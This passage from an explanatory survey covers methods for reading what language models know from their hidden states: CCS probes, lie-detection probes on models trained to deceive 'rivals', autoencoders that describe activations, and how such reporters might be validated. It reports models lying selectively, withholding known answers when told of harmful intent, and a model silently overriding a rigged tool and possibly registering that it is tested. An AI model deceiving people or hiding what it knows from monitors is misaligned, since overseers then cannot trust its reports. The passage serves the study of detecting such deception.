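Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It has four steps:

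1. Write each yes/no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the model's hidden state for each version.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" state from the "No" versions, so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word.
4. Train a probe to give each version a probability of being true, using no answer key.

In place of an answer key, the training minimises the sum of two penalties, averaged over the questions:

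consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

Here p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's probabilities for the two versions. Suppose the probe assigns 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01, because the two probabilities add up to 1.1 instead of 1. The confidence loss is 0.2², or 0.04. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything has a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25.

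Both losses fall to zero whether the two answers in a pair get probabilities of 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. Training can therefore sort the answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported results using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, which requires an answer key. They also describe how statements joined by "and" could, in principle, be used to identify the true group without labels.

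Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting them for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less across prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, against 6.1 for the models' answers.

Burns and colleagues then put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage the models to give more wrong answers. One model, UnifiedQA, fell in accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A method for eliciting latent knowledge needs to stay accurate in this way when the model's own answers get worse. But the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

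### What else would satisfy the two penalties?

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the two penalties do not single out truth, because a probe can satisfy both perfectly by tracking any property that divides questions into two groups. For example, a probe could give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 to every question containing the letter "z", and the reverse to every other question. It would be consistent and confident, so its loss would be zero, but its output would not depend on which answer is true.

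The proof does not show that training would ever find such a probe, because the property might be hard to read from the hidden states. What training finds depends on which properties stand out in those states, and Farquhar and colleagues showed that the prompt can change which ones do. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained probes without labels to separate positive reviews from negative ones. This worked well with an ordinary prompt. They then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes identified the added word with perfect accuracy.

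Real prompts rarely end in "Banana", so the researchers also tried something more natural. They introduced a character named Alice as an expert on film reviews and added a randomly chosen opinion from her to each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. However, the prompt said that everyone always copies Alice's answers, which made her opinion the expected answer. The probes may have picked up on that, so the failure is less clear than it seems. Farquhar and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that the probes only detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

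In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic correctly, except that she always got companies wrong because she disliked capitalism. It never stated her answer to the question at hand. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answers about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Other unsupervised methods mostly kept giving the right topic.

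Ordinary changes of format mattered too. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, unsupervised probes on Chinchilla did better when the prompt told the model to read each question literally. Farquhar and colleagues call this instruction an irrelevant detail, which seems too strong, since whether a popular saying is true can depend on how literally one takes it. More importantly, they point out that researchers without an answer key could not have known which prompt to prefer.

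They also found that CCS made much the same predictions as a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the data vary most and ignores consistency. The success of CCS therefore probably came mostly from comparing the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question, and little from requiring the answers to be logically consistent.

Future methods could add more conditions, such as requiring a probe's answers to related questions to be consistent. That would rule out "Banana", but it might not rule out Alice, because a capable model can represent other people's beliefs, which can be consistent too. Burns has suggested that a model contains few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the one for the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, since features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would all help a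 model predict internet text.

### Models that err on cue

A probe trained with labels performed well in all of these experiments. To test whether such probes are reliable when a model's answers aren't, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. They can train one to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contains a certain marker and correctly otherwise.

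Alex Mallen and colleagues built models of this kind in 2024. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), they found that probes on the middle layers usually recovered what the model knew. They also warned that a probe trained only on truthful contexts might be tracking either the correct answer or the model's output, because the two match in those contexts.

Jayabahu studied that ambiguity with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the other number. It answers with a letter, and the letters standing for 0 and 1 change on every trial, so a probe cannot rely on a particular letter. If the secret number is 1, the possible labels are:

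| User | True number | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, as a developer might train a lie detector on honest behaviour. The true number and the expected answer are identical in every training example, so the labels match both equally well. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. In conversations with rivals, the true number and the expected answer always differ, so any score's AUROCs for the two must add up to exactly 1, and the better it ranks one, the worse it ranks the other.

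The table shows how well probes on the final layer identified the true number in conversations with rivals. Jayabahu had trained some of the models with rewards for playing the game well and simply instructed others to deceive rivals.

| Model | Rivals given a false answer | AUROC, trained on allies only | AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
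| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true number perfectly from the same hidden states, so the AUROC of 0.006 does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The last two models gave every rival the same number, which was wrong about half the time, so they had not learned to lie selectively. Their ally-trained probes did not reverse.

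Lampinen and colleagues had a similar problem when a pretend "opposite day" inverted their probe, and they too responded by training on both kinds of conversation. In both studies, the probe worked better once its training included cases where the truth and the expected answer differed. Jayabahu's comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from including those cases, because the probes trained on both also had about twice as many examples.

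The game is also much easier than the camera problem. Its prompt states the secret number, so the probe may have read a copy of the number retained from the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu had an instructed Gemma-2-9B work out the number by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in deeper layers, so it was probably not reading a copied token. But none of the models deceived rivals reliably when they had to infer the number.

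The wording of the instructions also made probe results misleading. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals and trained a new ally-only probe for each. When tested on rivals, these probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, as though some wordings had inverted the model's representation of the truth. But a single probe trained on a reference wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one variant, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, though both were perfect on allies.

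Retraining a probe for each format can show whether information has been lost or has only moved to another direction. Given these results, the new training examples must also separate truth from the expected answer. But a fixed probe isn't always safer. When Jayabahu applied a probe from the original game to the queue version, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on one model, while new probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000.

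A direct translator and a human simulator are perfectly aliased because, on every question people can check, the truth matches what a well-informed person would believe. Jayabahu could resolve this kind of ambiguity because the experimenter knew the secret number even when the model lied. When tampering is perfectly disguised, nobody has the labels needed to resolve it.

### Which remedy suits which cause?

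When a model fails to give an answer that researchers know, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have failed to recall it, selected something else or withheld it. This table is a rough guide, based on the experiments described so far, to whether each remedy would bring out the right answer in each case.

| Remedy | Not stored | Not recalled | Not selected | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
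| More context | Only if the context contains clues | Often | Sometimes | Only if it removes the reason for withholding |
| Thinking | Only if the model can work the answer out | Often | Sometimes | Unlikely |
| Answer options | By luck or elimination | Often | Sometimes | Unlikely |
| Probe | Only by exploiting clues | Sometimes, if the researcher proposes the answer | Often | Often, if its training separated truth from the expected answer |
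| Further training | Yes, by teaching the fact | Often | Often | Often, in tests so far |

Each method in the table above helps with more than one cause, so a success rarely identifies the cause by itself. The next table shows what a success would and would not establish.

| Remedy | A success shows that | It does not show that |
|---|---|---|
| More context | The model can answer when given this context | It had stored the fact, if the context hints at the answer |
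| Thinking | The model can reach the answer with more computation | The answer was present before it started thinking |
| Answer options | The model can tell the answer from these alternatives | It could produce the answer, or reject more tempting alternatives |
| Probe | The hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones | The model uses that information, or the probe is tracking truth |
| Further training | The retrained model can answer | The original model already could |

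Failures show less, because a better prompt or probe could still turn up.

Combining remedies can narrow down the cause. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave 129 two-option questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence saying that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The model had evidently stored the facts, and both prompts included the options, so a missing fact or a simple failure of recall is unlikely to explain the drop. The statement of intent caused it, which suggests that the model was withholding what it knew.

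Guessing would score 50%, so the model was not consistently choosing the wrong option either. If it had, a user could have found every correct answer by picking the other option.

Goel and colleagues traced the effect to features associated with harm and refusal, which together reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Turning down a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. These are preliminary results on one model, but they suggest that withholding can work by disrupting how a model selects its answer, without a separate step in which it prepares a lie.

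### Is a readable signal a belief?

A signal that researchers can decode need not be a belief, so even a probe that separated true statements from false ones in every format tested might not have found what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work on negated statements raised doubts about truth probes, also made a conceptual objection, which Farquhar and colleagues summarise as the claim that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth.

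For example, a model might represent how often reliable sources assert a statement. That representation would separate true statements from false ones in nearly every case a researcher could check. It would also be consistent, since sources that assert a statement rarely assert its negation. But it would track what people write, so it would misclassify statements that people are wrong about.

One reply, from Farquhar and colleagues, is that something in a model's parameters makes its predictions consistently successful, and the aim is to get access to it, whether or not it deserves to be called a belief. That is reasonable for a developer who wants more accurate answers to ordinary questions. It is less helpful with the camera problem, where the developer has to choose between a signal that tracks what is happening and one that tracks what people would think is happening. The two signals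 have agreed on every case so far, and declining to call either one a belief doesn't help the developer choose between them.

Another reply is to count a signal as a belief only if the model acts on it. Researchers can test this by changing the signal and seeing whether the answers change. Jayabahu did this by pushing hidden states along the direction found by the probe trained on both kinds of conversation. In the rewarded Gemma-2-9B, this produced at most 2 truthful answers out of 1,000 at the layers and strengths tested. In another model, the direction from the ally-trained probe influenced the answers much more, although it was a less reliable indicator of the truth.

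This shows that the direction from which researchers can best read a fact may not be the one that controls the model's behaviour. The models must still have used the true number somehow, because lying reliably to a rival means giving the opposite of the true number. The intervention also pushed every trial the same way, so it couldn't distinguish a change in the represented number from a general push towards answering "1".

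A signal is a better candidate for a belief if it stays accurate across formats, changes when the model gets new evidence and affects several kinds of behaviour in the expected way. A simulated character's belief could pass some of these tests while the model is playing the character. The hardest part is therefore showing that the signal belongs to the model rather than to a character, and that it persists beyond the current prompt.

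### Turning hidden states into text

A probe detects only what its designer chose to look for. Newer tools describe a hidden state in ordinary language, which could reveal information nobody thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool at Anthropic. The tool uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns a hidden state into a text description, and the other estimates the hidden state from that description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the estimate as close as possible to the original.

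They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt state) / (average squared error of always guessing the average state)

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The tools in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions captured much of the variation in the hidden states but missed at least a fifth of it.

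In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a rigged calculation tool. The tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing its computation supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the answer itself. The researchers took these references as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to mislead anyone.

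This training avoids one pressure towards becoming a human simulator because it does not reward descriptions for pleasing human judges, but it doesn't reward them for being true either. Descriptions often contained false details about the text the model was reading. For instance, one description for a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.

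Those error rates come from claims about the text, which the researchers could check more easily than claims about what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when it didn't say so. Nobody can observe that suspicion directly, so they checked whether their measurement changed when it should. The measurement flagged tests more often than ordinary use, and less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. It flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

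This is good evidence that the descriptions respond to something about testing. It is weaker evidence of a belief, because the same pattern would appear if the hidden state recorded only that the text resembled a test. Interventions help a little. In one experiment, researchers edited descriptions to state that the model's instructions penalised even numbers instead of rewarding them. When they fed the resulting change back into the model, it gave more odd numbers. In another experiment, replacing a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

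Developers have a growing reason to want such tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more this way, their written reasoning reveals less. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey argues that the risk of no longer being able to see a model's reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states directly. Investigations of unwanted behaviour also often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

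### What could serve as a record?

Survey researchers can check some answers against records. If someone says they voted, an official list may show whether they did. By comparing many answers with the list, researchers can learn which wording gets the most honest reports. They can't do this for opinions, such as what a person sincerely thinks about abortion, because no list records them.

To validate a reporter, researchers would need to know both what is true and what the model knew. An ordinary factual test has an answer key, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model knew the right one. Researchers know both in experiments with planted secrets, because they gave the model the information and a reason not to reveal it, but they know neither in the camera problem.

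Researchers could stage the missing cases. For example, they could tamper with a camera, show only the picture to the people who label it, and then compare the reporter's answers with what actually happened. A reporter that repeated the labellers' mistake would be acting as a human simulator. One that reported the tampering would have passed the test, but only for the kinds of tampering the researchers had thought of.

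Extending that result to other cases assumes that the reporter makes similar errors there. Survey researchers make a comparable assumption if they check answers to a question about voting against records and then trust the same wording for something that leaves no record. This kind of assumption failed badly for some of Jayabahu's ally-trained probes. They were perfect on conversations with allies, where the answers were easy to verify, but ranked the answers almost exactly backwards on the same model's conversations with rivals.
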